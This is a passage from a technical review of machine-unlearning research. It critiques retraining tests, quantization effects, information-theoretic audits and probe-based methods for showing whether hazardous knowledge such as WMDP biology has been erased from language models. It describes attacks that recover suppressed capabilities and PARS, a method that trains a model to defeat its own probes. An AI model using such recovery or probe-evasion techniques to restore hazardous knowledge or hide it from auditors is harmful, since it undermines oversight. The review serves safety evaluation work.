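The lower bound rises twentyfold without training on any question. Arditi and Chughtai used the original model to identify the disturbance, but they applied the same correction to every biology question, so it could hardly have supplied the individual answers. Ordinary biology knowledge may account for part of the recovered score, since a model that can process a question coherently again can also rule out implausible options.

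They interpret the accuracy that their correction did not restore as a sign of deeper unlearning. They hypothesize that RMU had repurposed some of the neurons that the model used for hazardous topics, but their attempts to check this were inconclusive. The missing accuracy only measures the limits of this one correction, and stronger tests have recovered more. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of RMU models, in some cases without training them on any hazardous material.

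### Deeb and Roger's retraining test

Further training (fine-tuning) often restores unlearned answers, but this doesn't show whether the model had kept them or learned them again. Researchers can measure how quickly the answers return, but nobody knows how fast a return would indicate that the model had kept them. Some methods also deliberately slow down fine-tuning without removing any knowledge.

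Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by using facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. They unlearn all the facts, split them at random into a training part T and a test part V, retrain the unlearned model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. The retraining never includes the facts in V, so if the model can now recall them, they must have still been in its weights after unlearning. Retraining on T can reveal them because unlearning often creates a general tendency not to output a type of fact, and training on some facts of that type weakens the tendency for all of them.

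They define the best unlearning method as the one that minimises

the highest average accuracy on V that any attack given T can achieve

Their experiments try one kind of attack, so the accuracy they measure is a lower bound on this maximum.

They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and four collections of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century;
- MMLU questions, grouped into categories with little in common;
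- WMDP questions, after removing those that overlapped;
- randomly generated birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

Each collection had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits (628 facts) formed T and the fifth formed V, and the researchers averaged over two choices of V. Besides RMU, they tested gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the facts to forget while lowering it on facts to keep, and an unlearning method that trains the model on random incorrect answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. For the main results, they chose settings that reduced accuracy on the knowledge to be kept by no more than 5%.

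Their measure of success for an attack is the recovery rate:

(accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For the three collections the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. The sampling error on each accuracy was at most about 5.5 percentage points.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from 25% to 70%. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge had survived in all these cases.

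Deeb and Roger ran the same test on the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of its lost accuracy on the WMDP questions. This directly contradicts the conclusion from the linear probes. With the historical dates, they also strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on V.

They also tested whether the method detects facts that are certainly present. They trained the first half of a model's layers on the invented birthdays until the model got 98% right, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. They also made the model keep giving other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't withhold all birthdays. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the chosen people to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%.

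### Independence and invented facts

The test depends on T revealing almost nothing about V. The published WMDP does not meet this condition because it contains near-duplicates and many questions that test the same skill. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785, which also removed many suitable ones. They checked the most similar remaining pairs by hand.

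The invented birthdays allowed a direct check of independence. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Chance is 25%, and some of the difference probably comes from reporting the best of several training runs. This check is hard to repeat for facts learned in pretraining, because it requires a model that has read nearly everything except those facts. Models trained on filtered text come closest. For the other three collections, independence is a matter of judgement.

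The leak could explain the main result, though, only if retraining on 628 questions taught a model most of what it once knew about the other 157. This is hard to believe for the dates, since knowing the year Pac-Man came out doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. It is more plausible for WMDP, because retraining may restore a model's ability to guess from general biology, and the recovered score would then include answers that it never specifically knew.

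For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers dropped below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that never saw them would have about the same rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to unlearn than what a model learns in pretraining. Benchmarks that insert facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them may therefore make a method look more robust than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

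An earlier version of this experiment also shows how sensitive the test is to its data. A few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and replace the duplicates, most of the recovery under those two unlearning methods disappeared.

Low accuracy on V is better evidence of removal than a failed linear probe, because this test has detected hidden facts when they were known to be there. Still, it does not give an upper bound on the information in the weights, which Deeb and Roger call only "probably low" in such a case. They expect the test to fail if a model stores each hidden fact in a different part of the network, since training on some facts would then not help recover the rest. The result also depends on how extensively the tester searches over training settings. On a model that other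 researchers had designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger searched more extensively than usual and recovered as much accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. A smaller search might have recovered less.

### Compression and newer unlearning methods

People who run open-weight models usually compress them first, often by rounding each weight to one of 16 values (4-bit quantization). In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that the unlearning methods they measured typically changed a weight by an amount 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding can erase the change and bring back the original behaviour.

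Compressing a model by rounding its weights is an unusually clean test of whether it still contains hazardous knowledge. Rounding is a fixed calculation on the weights that uses no new data, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the answers. If a model gets clearly better at hazardous questions after rounding, the knowledge was already in the full-precision weights rather than relearned.

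The effects were uneven. On WMDP biology, a Llama model scored 76.3% before unlearning, 26.0% after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 31.0% after compression. This rise is weak evidence about hazardous knowledge in particular, because the unlearning had also reduced the model's MMLU score from 60.3% to 23.5%, which is below chance. The largest rise was on cybersecurity, where the accuracy of a Qwen model unlearned with SimNPO went from 27.0% to 40.3%. In many other cases, accuracy stayed the same or fell. Sadhu and colleagues did not test RMU.

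They propose MANSU, a method that concentrates its changes in a small part of the network and makes each one large enough to survive rounding. After unlearning with MANSU, Llama's biology accuracy was 43.0% before compression and 39.0% after. The unlearning survived compression, but the model still did much better than chance.

Sadhu and colleagues also propose a new measure of erasure, Circuit Attribution Divergence. It estimates which internal connections produce the hazardous answers in the original model, then calculates how much their contributions have changed after unlearning. A value near 0 means that the connections are intact, and a value near 1 is supposed to mean that they have been dismantled. MANSU scored 1.14 on biology, even though the model still answered 43% of the questions correctly. SimNPO scored 1.43 on a Llama model whose general knowledge had collapsed. A model can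 therefore score high when it retains hazardous knowledge or when unlearning has damaged the whole model, and Sadhu and colleagues say that the measure alone does not certify erasure.

Some newer methods resist retraining better. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, compared their method with RMU and four other standard methods on three models, retraining each unlearned model on hazardous data separate from the test questions. They traced the standard methods' weakness to where those methods change the network. In a Llama model, 33% to 41% of the weight changes they analysed fell in the 50 directions that varied most on hazardous text. Later fine-tuning concentrates on the same directions, so it easily reverses the changes. RepSelect avoids these directions, and about 6% of its analysed changes fell in them.

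After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the correct answer was still 4 to 40 times as large as the best rival's. These ratios can make its advantage look larger than it is, because Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had disturbed the model's ordinary text by a small fixed amount. In their WMDP biology example, the closest rivals had hardly unlearned anything by then, so RepSelect's reduction was being compared with a very small one. The biology test also had only 95 questions.

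Sondej and colleagues also tried an attack designed around RepSelect's mechanism, and it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. But they had tuned all the methods, including their own, to withstand the fine-tuning attack used in the main comparison, so a different attack could recover more of the unlearned knowledge.

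## Two information audits of unlearned models

Li and colleagues could only compare the accuracy of their WMDP probes with guessing. Two later audits estimate how much information remains after unlearning, and compare the unlearned model with both the original and a reference model retrained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model is a sensible standard because it approximates a model that never saw the data.

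### A change to the last layer only

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers, not language models. In their simplest task, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, has to forget one class. Researchers usually judge success by comparing the network's outputs with those of a retrained network.

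To test these comparisons, Jeon and colleagues built a method that freezes the encoder, meaning every layer before the last, and trains only the last layer to copy the original outputs with the forgotten class ruled out. This took 6.2 seconds. The altered network never recognised the forgotten class, and its accuracy on test images was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for the retrained network.

It also did well on subtler output tests. A membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in a model's training data, labelled 10.6% of the forgotten images as training data for the retrained network and 2.1% for the altered one. That difference is not small, but all five published methods in the same comparison had larger ones. In a broader comparison, some other methods came closer to the retrained network.

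The altered network's encoder was identical to the original, so it retained all its information about the forgotten class. Jeon and colleagues then checked other unlearned networks by freezing their encoders and training a new last layer on 2% of the original data. The retrained network reached at most 41% accuracy on new images of the forgotten class, while networks unlearned by three published methods exceeded 82%.

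### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues' audit measures the encoder. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise, and let Z be the activations at one layer. They estimate I(Y;Z) with InfoNCE, a lower bound. The critic for each layer is a fresh copy of the network's later layers, with random starting weights, plus a linear layer and one trainable vector for each value of Y. They then calculate

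ID(model) = sum over layers of [ I(Y;Z) in the model − I(Y;Z) in the retrained network ]

IDI = ID(unlearned network) / ID(original network)

The Information Difference Index (IDI) is 1 if the unlearned network has as much information as the original and 0 if it has as much as the retrained one. A negative score means the unlearned network has less than the retrained one. In practice, the IDI uses only the last few layers, where the original and retrained networks differ most.

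| Method | What it does | CIFAR-10, one class | ImageNet, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Leaves the encoder unchanged | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SALUN | Trains selected weights on random labels | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | Trains on random labels for the forgotten images | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on the other images | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| SCRUB | Imitates the original on images to keep and diverges from it on the rest | −0.056 | 0.517 |
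| EU-10 | Retrains the last ten layers from scratch | −0.349 | −0.051 |
| COLA | Packs the classes to keep into tight clusters, then fine-tunes | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The last-layer method's score of 1.000 follows from the formula, because the method keeps the original encoder. The control is therefore good evidence against output tests, but it does not show that the index would detect information that unlearning had re-encoded.

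Scores can change a lot between datasets. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB scores better than retraining, but on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it keeps about half of the extra information. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues designed after seeing how other methods scored, is close to zero on both. Low scores can also come from general damage to the model. EU-10's accuracy on ImageNet test images was 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the retrained network. In a longer version under the same title, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) warn against using the index alone for this reason.

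### Whether the comparison cancels the bias

InfoNCE estimates are usually too low, but the index uses differences between them, so the errors might cancel. They would cancel exactly if every estimate were a × (true information) + b, with the same a and b for all three networks, because subtraction removes b and division removes a.

Giving all three networks the same critic design makes this more plausible. But the size of the error depends on how a network encodes the information, which unlearning can change. The difference between two lower bounds is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.42 bits for the original network and 0.32 for the retrained one, and both figures are 0.02 too low. If the unlearned network still has the original's full 0.44 bits, but 0.12 of them are in a form that the critic cannot detect, the estimate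 for the unlearned network is also 0.32. Its index is then 0, although it has lost no information.

Networks with random weights scored −1.28 on the index for CIFAR-10 and −2.96 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Jeon and colleagues count this in the index's favour, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the forgotten class. But if a network gives different pictures different activations, those activations have the maximum true mutual information with the class, even if the weights are random. The original and retrained networks probably do this too, so the index computed from true values would be zero divided by zero.

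So the index is closer to a measure of usable information, meaning how easily one critic design can find the class. That is reasonable to measure, but another critic might rank the networks differently. On CIFAR-10, an attack that reads activations identified forgotten images with 99.4% success in SCRUB's network, even though SCRUB's index was below zero. The attack's success rate was 94.9% in the retrained network and nearly 100% in the original. This evidence is limited because the attack may have detected something other than the class, and attacks of this type gave erratic results on CIFAR-100.

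Jeon and colleagues support their use of InfoNCE by noting that all the estimates fall between zero and H(Y), the highest possible value, but an estimator that always returned zero would also pass that check.

Retraining is also impractical for a large language model because it means repeating pretraining. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference. This preserves the order of the scores but changes their values. On CIFAR-100, a method that retrains the last five layers scored 0.06 against the retrained network, 0.23 against one substitute and −0.25 against another. Without the retrained network, a score of zero only means that the model matches the reference the auditor chose.

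### Splitting information between two models

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, audited language models. Their Y is 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. B is the original model's representation of the text, and U is the unlearned model's. A technique called partial information decomposition splits what the two representations jointly reveal about Y into four parts:

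I(Y;B,U) = unique to B + unique to U + redundant + synergistic

I(Y;B) = unique to B + redundant

I(Y;U) = unique to U + redundant

Suppose Y is a fair coin toss. If B and U each contain a copy of Y, the whole bit is redundant. If only B has a copy, the bit is unique to B. Synergistic information is available only from B and U together. For example, B could be a separate coin toss while U records whether B matches Y. Neither alone reveals anything about Y, but together they determine it.

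The three equations have four unknown parts, so the split also requires a definition of at least one part. Researchers have proposed several definitions. Goel and colleagues call the redundant part residual knowledge, because both the original and unlearned models have it, and they call the part unique to B unlearned knowledge.

The third equation implies that the unlearned model can have information about Y even when residual knowledge is exactly zero, because some of that information may be unique to U. Goel and colleagues expect this unique information to shrink during unlearning and do not report it. But unlearning could also create it. For example, RMU produces large activations on the forget set, which could identify a text as part of that set even if nothing in the original representation did.

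### Two probes that have to agree

To estimate the redundant part, Goel and colleagues train two logistic-regression probes to predict Y, one on each model's final hidden layer. Training minimises

½ × loss(probe on B) + ½ × loss(probe on U) + β × (average disagreement between their predictions)

where β sets the penalty for disagreeing. Residual knowledge is H(Y) minus the average of the two losses. If both probes make the same prediction for every text, then both representations contain whatever the prediction reveals about Y.

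The estimate is valid only if the probes agree. Suppose B reveals a one-bit Y completely and U reveals nothing. Without the penalty, the losses are 0 and 1 bit, which average to half a bit, so the formula gives half a bit of residual knowledge when the true amount is zero. An auditor should therefore check how much the probes still disagree before trusting a high estimate. If the probes agree and the losses are accurate averages over new texts, the estimate is a lower bound on the redundant information, since better probes could find more.

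### Results on TOFU and MUSE

TOFU is a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. A model learns about all of them by fine-tuning and then has to forget some. MUSE uses BBC news articles and material related to Harry Potter. Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. NPO and its variant SimNPO treat the answers to forget as examples of bad responses. Forget quality is an output test of how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one. These are the Llama results, with information in bits:

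| Method | Forget quality, TOFU | Unlearned knowledge, TOFU | Residual knowledge, TOFU | Sum of the two, TOFU | Residual knowledge, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
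| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – | – |

The audit can distinguish models whose outputs score the same. For Gemma on TOFU, NPO and SimNPO both had a forget quality of 0.73, but their residual knowledge was 0.23 and 0.13 bits, respectively. If half the texts belong to the forget set, 0.41 bits corresponds to a classifier that identifies membership with about 86% accuracy, RMU's 0.08 bits to about 66%, and the retrained model's 0.002 bits to about 53%. All five methods left clearly more residual knowledge on TOFU than retraining did. Goel and colleagues give no retrained control for MUSE.

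However, the numbers are inconsistent. By the second equation, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to I(Y;B), which depends only on the original model, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama on TOFU, it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. That spread is more than three times RMU's residual knowledge, so an error of this size could easily change the verdict on RMU.

RMU has the lowest measured residual knowledge for all three models on both benchmarks, which should worry anyone hoping to clear models with the audit. Deeb and Roger's retraining test recovered most of what RMU had suppressed, including invented birthdays that a model had learned by fine-tuning, much as models learn about TOFU's fictional authors. As with the WMDP probes, RMU's disturbance could explain the low reading even if the weights still store the facts.

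The target, Y, also differs from the one a hazard audit needs. It indicates whether a text is in the forget set, not what the model knows about the text's subject. In Goel and colleagues' TOFU examples, the texts outside the forget set are questions about authors the model should remember, and the original model had learned about both groups. A probe may separate the groups by the authors' names alone, without detecting any knowledge of their books. A model could also still know an author's books without representing that author as one to forget. For this method to audit hazardous knowledge, Y would have to be the answers to hazardous questions.

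### Correlation with known attacks

Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual knowledge predicts how easily attacks can undo unlearning. They used two attacks from Łucki and colleagues, one that fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples and one that removes a direction from its activations. Residual knowledge correlated with attack success at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. Scores from a standard membership inference attack had weaker correlations with attack success, from 0.24 to 0.51.

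The ordinary correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 between the measure and attack success are useful evidence that the measure tracks something real. But they account for about a fifth to a half of the variation in attack success. A correlation across many models also doesn't establish that the models with the lowest scores are safe, and those are the models a certificate would cover.

### An alarm without clearance

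Goel and colleagues write that confidence in unlearning increases as residual knowledge approaches zero, "potentially serving as a robust certificate of unlearning". They also state that their method gives a lower bound on the true amount of residual knowledge, and that a high score therefore definitely indicates incomplete unlearning.

The lower bound supports the second claim but not the first. Suppose a regulator allows at most 0.05 bits. If a valid lower bound is 0.08 bits, the true amount exceeds the limit and the model fails. If the lower bound is 0.01 bits, the true amount could be 0.01, 0.05 or 1 bit, so the auditor cannot pass the model.

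In the TOFU experiment, for example, the author's name in a question determines whether the question belongs to the forget set. The original and retrained models' representations almost certainly both preserve the name, so the redundant information is about one bit if half the questions are in the forget set. The estimate for the retrained model was 0.002 bits, which is correct as a lower bound but would be about 500 times too small as an upper bound. It is evidence only about what a pair of agreeing logistic-regression probes can extract.

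Goel and colleagues' use of Fano's inequality does not fill the gap. They use a simplified form:

error rate ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − log 2) / log 2

For a yes-or-no label, H(Y) is at most log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the inequality gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. With equal groups, the full form would turn a proved upper limit of 0.08 bits into a cap of about 66% on every attacker's accuracy, but the probes do not provide such a limit.

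In their limitations section, Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give certified guarantees, but they argue that a lower bound is a practical strength because audits are mainly meant to detect risk. Their argument holds when an auditor wants grounds to reject a model. For a low score to be informative too, the auditor would have to test the method on models known to contain hidden information and measure how often it misses that information, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. Even then, the miss rate would apply only to information hidden in similar ways.

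Goel and colleagues also use the probes to decide which questions a deployed model should answer. The model declines when both probes confidently place a question in the forget set. For Llama with RMU, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and reduced a measure of general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49. It is a helpful extra safeguard, but each decision to answer relies on a low score. In one example, the original model's probe gave a 95% probability that the question was in the forget set, and the unlearned model's probe gave 17%. The system would therefore answer, even if the second probe had missed knowledge that remained in the model.

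### The best attacker's advantage

Bakkali and Merimi (2026) also confuse the direction of a bound in *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity*, a survey of systems that remember documents. They define leakage after deletion as the mutual information between the deleted material and what the system still stores. They propose to estimate it with a "probe-based upper bound", which is the advantage over chance of the best attacker who tries to infer membership or some attribute. Their deletion procedure ends by issuing a certificate based on this number.

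The phrase would be correct in one special case, where the secret is a yes-or-no attribute with equal odds and the attacker is the best possible one. If that attacker is right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and certainty, the model stores at most half a bit about the secret. But an auditor only has the best attacker found so far, and a better one may exist. A deleted document also contains much more than one yes-or-no attribute.

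Bakkali and Merimi correctly add that their measure of forgetting is relative to the class of probes used, but their procedure is still supposed to produce a certificate that bounds leakage. They present the procedure as a specification and state that current document systems do not implement this step.

### Hazardous concepts behind matched refusals

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an internal audit to warn of danger, but did not claim to measure mutual information. They gave two groups of Qwen1.5 models the same safety training, after first training one group on 1,000 harmful examples. Both groups then complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test.

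Their probe translates a model's internal states into the words they most strongly suggest. A language model that isn't shown which group a state came from then judges whether each of the top 20 words expresses a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. During refusals, the probe generally found more such words in the models with earlier harmful training. The difference was small, about a tenth of a word per list, and it was reversed in some categories of harm. After further harmful training on the same 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter models complied with 45% of requests if they had the earlier exposure and 33% if they did not, but this gap had disappeared by 800 examples.

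Yang and colleagues also repeated the measurement with a simpler method of translating states into words. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the main method found a difference of 0.111 words and the simpler one found −0.006. An auditor using only the simpler method would have seen no sign of that model's earlier harmful training.

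## PARS, a method that trains a model against its own probes

The probes in Goel and colleagues' audit only had to recognise texts from the forget set. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by training probes to write out the forgotten answers, and recovered content that unlearned models no longer produced. They also proposed Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), an unlearning method that trains a model to defeat such probes. They start from a theorem about how a model's hidden states can contain information that does not appear in its output.

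### Directions that the output ignores

Let R be the vector in the model's last hidden layer and S the sensitive content, such as the answer to a question. The output layer multiplies R by a matrix W and adds a constant vector, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program samples the next token, Z, from them. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

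Now choose a direction v in the space of representations. If moving R one unit along v adds the same amount to every score, give or take ε, then v is ε-insensitive. Relative to v, one can write any representation as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

where r₀ is the average representation, μ_S is the average position along v for a given S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. The theorem assumes that ζ is Gaussian with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of both S and the context C (the prompt and the answer so far). It then states two bounds:

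I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance if μ_S is Gaussian and is smaller otherwise. The lower bound treats the position along v as a signal, μ_S, plus Gaussian noise, and calculates how much information about the signal remains. For the upper bound, changing S shifts each score by at most ε times the change in μ_S, apart from a shift common to all scores, which softmax cancels. Shifting every score by at most η changes the output distribution by at most η²/2 nats, and averaging over pairs of values of S gives the bound.

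For example, let μ_S be Gaussian with variance 1, τ² = 0.25 and ε = 0.1. The hidden state carries at least ½ log 5 = 0.80 nats about S, while the output contains at most 0.01. Reducing ε to zero removes all information about S from the output but does not change the lower bound of 0.80 nats for the hidden state.

Both bounds are derived from an assumed model of the representation, not estimated from samples, so they avoid the sampling problems of MINE and vCLUB. But Reisizadeh and colleagues don't measure ε, μ_S or τ in any real network. The upper bound also limits only what the output reveals. A certificate would need an upper bound on the information in the hidden state, for which the theorem gives only a lower bound.

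### What the assumptions exclude

The assumptions are restrictive. If ξ is independent of S, all the information the hidden state contains about S lies along the single direction v. If other directions also contain information about S, the output can reveal it no matter how small ε is. If S has finitely many values, like the answers to a four-choice question, μ_S does too, which makes its entropy power, and therefore the lower bound, zero.

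A worse problem is that no ordinary language model can satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the noise. The theorem assumes that ζ and ξ are Gaussian with positive variance and independent of C and S. But a language model calculates R from C by a fixed procedure, so C and S together determine ζ and ξ, which can then be independent of C and S only if they never vary. Conditioning on C also makes the upper bound uninformative for such a model. Once C is fixed, so is R, and Z varies only through random sampling, so I(S;Z|C) is zero even for a model that always prints the right answer.

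The qualitative point still holds, because it needs very little mathematics. If a network stores a yes-or-no answer as +1 or −1 along a direction with ε = 0, and nowhere else, then R contains the whole bit and Z contains none of it.

Experiments on real networks broadly support this picture. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that many unlearning methods for classifiers work mainly by misaligning the last layer with the features it receives. A simple linear probe on those features recovered nearly the original accuracy. For language models, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that hidden states before and after unlearning were very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end. This evidence is suggestive, though a fact might depend on a change too small to affect the overall similarity. The late divergence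 also suggests that several layers take part in the suppression, whereas the theorem covers only the final matrix.

### Probes that write out the answer

Li and colleagues' WMDP probes chose among four answer letters, while the generative probe produces text, one token at a time, from the hidden states at one layer. It starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer. Reisizadeh and colleagues then freeze the rest of the model and train the probe on 80% of the forget set's questions to predict the tokens of the correct answers. They test it on the other 20% and repeat this at each layer.

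They tested three models, one per benchmark: a 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU, Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles, and Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology, with the questions rewritten to have open answers. On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from its hidden layers than from its output. On MUSE, probes at several layers recovered passages of articles that the unlearned models hardly reproduced themselves. For factual questions about the articles, the probes beat the models' own answers in the final layers. In one example, the question was in what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM gave three different wrong years, but probes at layer 28 of each model wrote the right one, 2005. (SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.)

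The WMDP result is the most relevant to hazardous knowledge. A language model judge scored outputs near zero for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, yet the probes recovered substantial content. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but was substantially more vulnerable to the generative probe. RMU had looked the cleanest in Goel and colleagues' audit, which used other benchmarks.

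The results don't show how much more the generative probes found than the linear ones, because the linear results are accuracies on four-choice questions and the generative results are a judge's grades for free text. The generative probe may itself be a linear map from a hidden vector to a score for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 2 7B, such a map has about 131 million weights. A model might retain enough to pick the right answer from four but not enough to write it out, so the generative probe may not be a strictly stronger measure than classification, although Reisizadeh and colleagues call it one.

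Some of what the probes recovered may also come from their own training. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a random split puts most of each author's questions in the training set, and the answers tend to repeat names, genres and book titles. On WMDP, the judge's grades allow for partial leaks, so a probe trained on a thousand biology answers could earn some credit just by staying on topic. Training the same probe on a model that never saw the forget set would control for this, but the experiments compare unlearned models only with the original. The samples are also small. MUSE has 100 questions, which leaves 20 for testing, and an average over 20 questions can easily be off by 20 points. The clearest evidence comes from cases where a model outputs a wrong answer but the probe recovers the right one from the same model, especially for arbitrary facts such as dates.

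### The two optimisations in PARS

PARS attaches generative probes to four layers and alternates between two goals. The inner optimisation trains the probes φ to predict the forget set from the hidden states as well as they can. The outer one changes the model's weights θ to minimise

forget loss + α × (retain loss) − β × (average loss of the trained probes)

The forget loss is the same as NPO's, and the retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on text the model should keep. The minus sign rewards the model for making the probes fail. Training takes two to three times as long as with NPO alone.

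*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) had already used a probe to guide unlearning. The probe separates harmful from safe representations, and training pushes the harmful ones across the boundary. PARS has a stricter objective, which requires that the probes be unable to reconstruct the text. But a model can satisfy this objective by re-encoding the information, as in the tweet experiments.

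### Results and the headline figures

In their summary of PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues report perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leak@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers contains the forgotten fact. They also report that, after relearning on MUSE, PARS had 61% less verbatim recall and 19% less factual recall than SAM. Their detailed results are much more modest. All scores here are out of 100, and lower is better:

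| Test | Original model | Best other method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, single answer | 26.7 | 15.6 (SimNPO) | 13.0 |
| TOFU, leak@64 | 84.3 | 75.9 (NPO) | 73.7 |
| TOFU, single answer after relearning | – | 20.4 (NPO) | 20.4 |
| MUSE, verbatim recall | 56.3 | 0.0 (SURE and SAM) | 0.9 |
| MUSE, factual recall | 63.7 | 38.7 (SURE) | 40.1 |
| MUSE, leak@64 | 96.4 | 83.3 (SAM) | 80.6 |
| MUSE, verbatim recall after relearning | – | 39.5 (SURE) | 26.8 |
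| MUSE, factual recall after relearning | – | 49.5 (SURE) | 45.3 |

By the detailed scores, leak@64 fell by 13%, not the headline 82.7%. SAM scored 41.3 and 50.1 after relearning, so the reductions relative to SAM are 35% and 10%, not the headline 61% and 19%. The headline figures may come from an earlier round of experiments. The detailed scores are safer to rely on, and they show that much of the forgotten material could still be recovered.

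How much knowledge remained after PARS depends on what a model without that knowledge would score. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 64-answer test on a TOFU model retrained without the forget set. That model scored 56.5, as 64 tries allow many lucky guesses. Measured against that score, PARS closed a little over a third of the gap between the original model and the retrained one.

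Its lead over NPO on this test is also smaller than the gap between NPO's own scores in different experiments, 69.2 in 2025 and 75.9 in 2026. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed in 2025, samples answers from the model and trains it not to give the ones that leak. It scored 2.9, which is far better than PARS's score but far below that of a model that never saw the data. By the 2026 paper's own argument, such a score might reflect suppressed outputs more than erased knowledge.

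### Were the evaluating probes independent?

For the evaluation, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained new probes on each finished model. Like the probes inside PARS, these were decoders that predict tokens from one layer's hidden states. The published example, in which a probe on the PARS model answered the stag-party question with "2 Silicon Valley techies", comes from layer 28, one of the four layers that PARS had trained against. The probe's failure there shows that the training generalised to a new probe of the same kind, but it gives little reason to expect a nonlinear probe, or one that combines several layers, to fail too.

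Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested a similar method more widely. They trained a small model, Pythia-70M, so that a linear probe could not distinguish passages it had memorised, such as software licences, from paraphrases, and they refitted the probe every 25 steps. They then tried eight families of classifier on activations averaged over all token positions, although the training had covered only the last position. The best classifier was 97.9% accurate. After they extended the training to averaged positions, the accuracy of a fresh linear probe fell to 54.8% at one middle layer, but the best of the eight families still reached 78.9% there.

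These percentages call for caution because the pool of passages was tiny and the scoring let an attacker flip a probe's answers. Under that scoring, a linear probe trained on shuffled labels reached 92.9% at its best layer about one time in twenty. The 78.9% is therefore weak evidence that information survived, though the experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of classifier.

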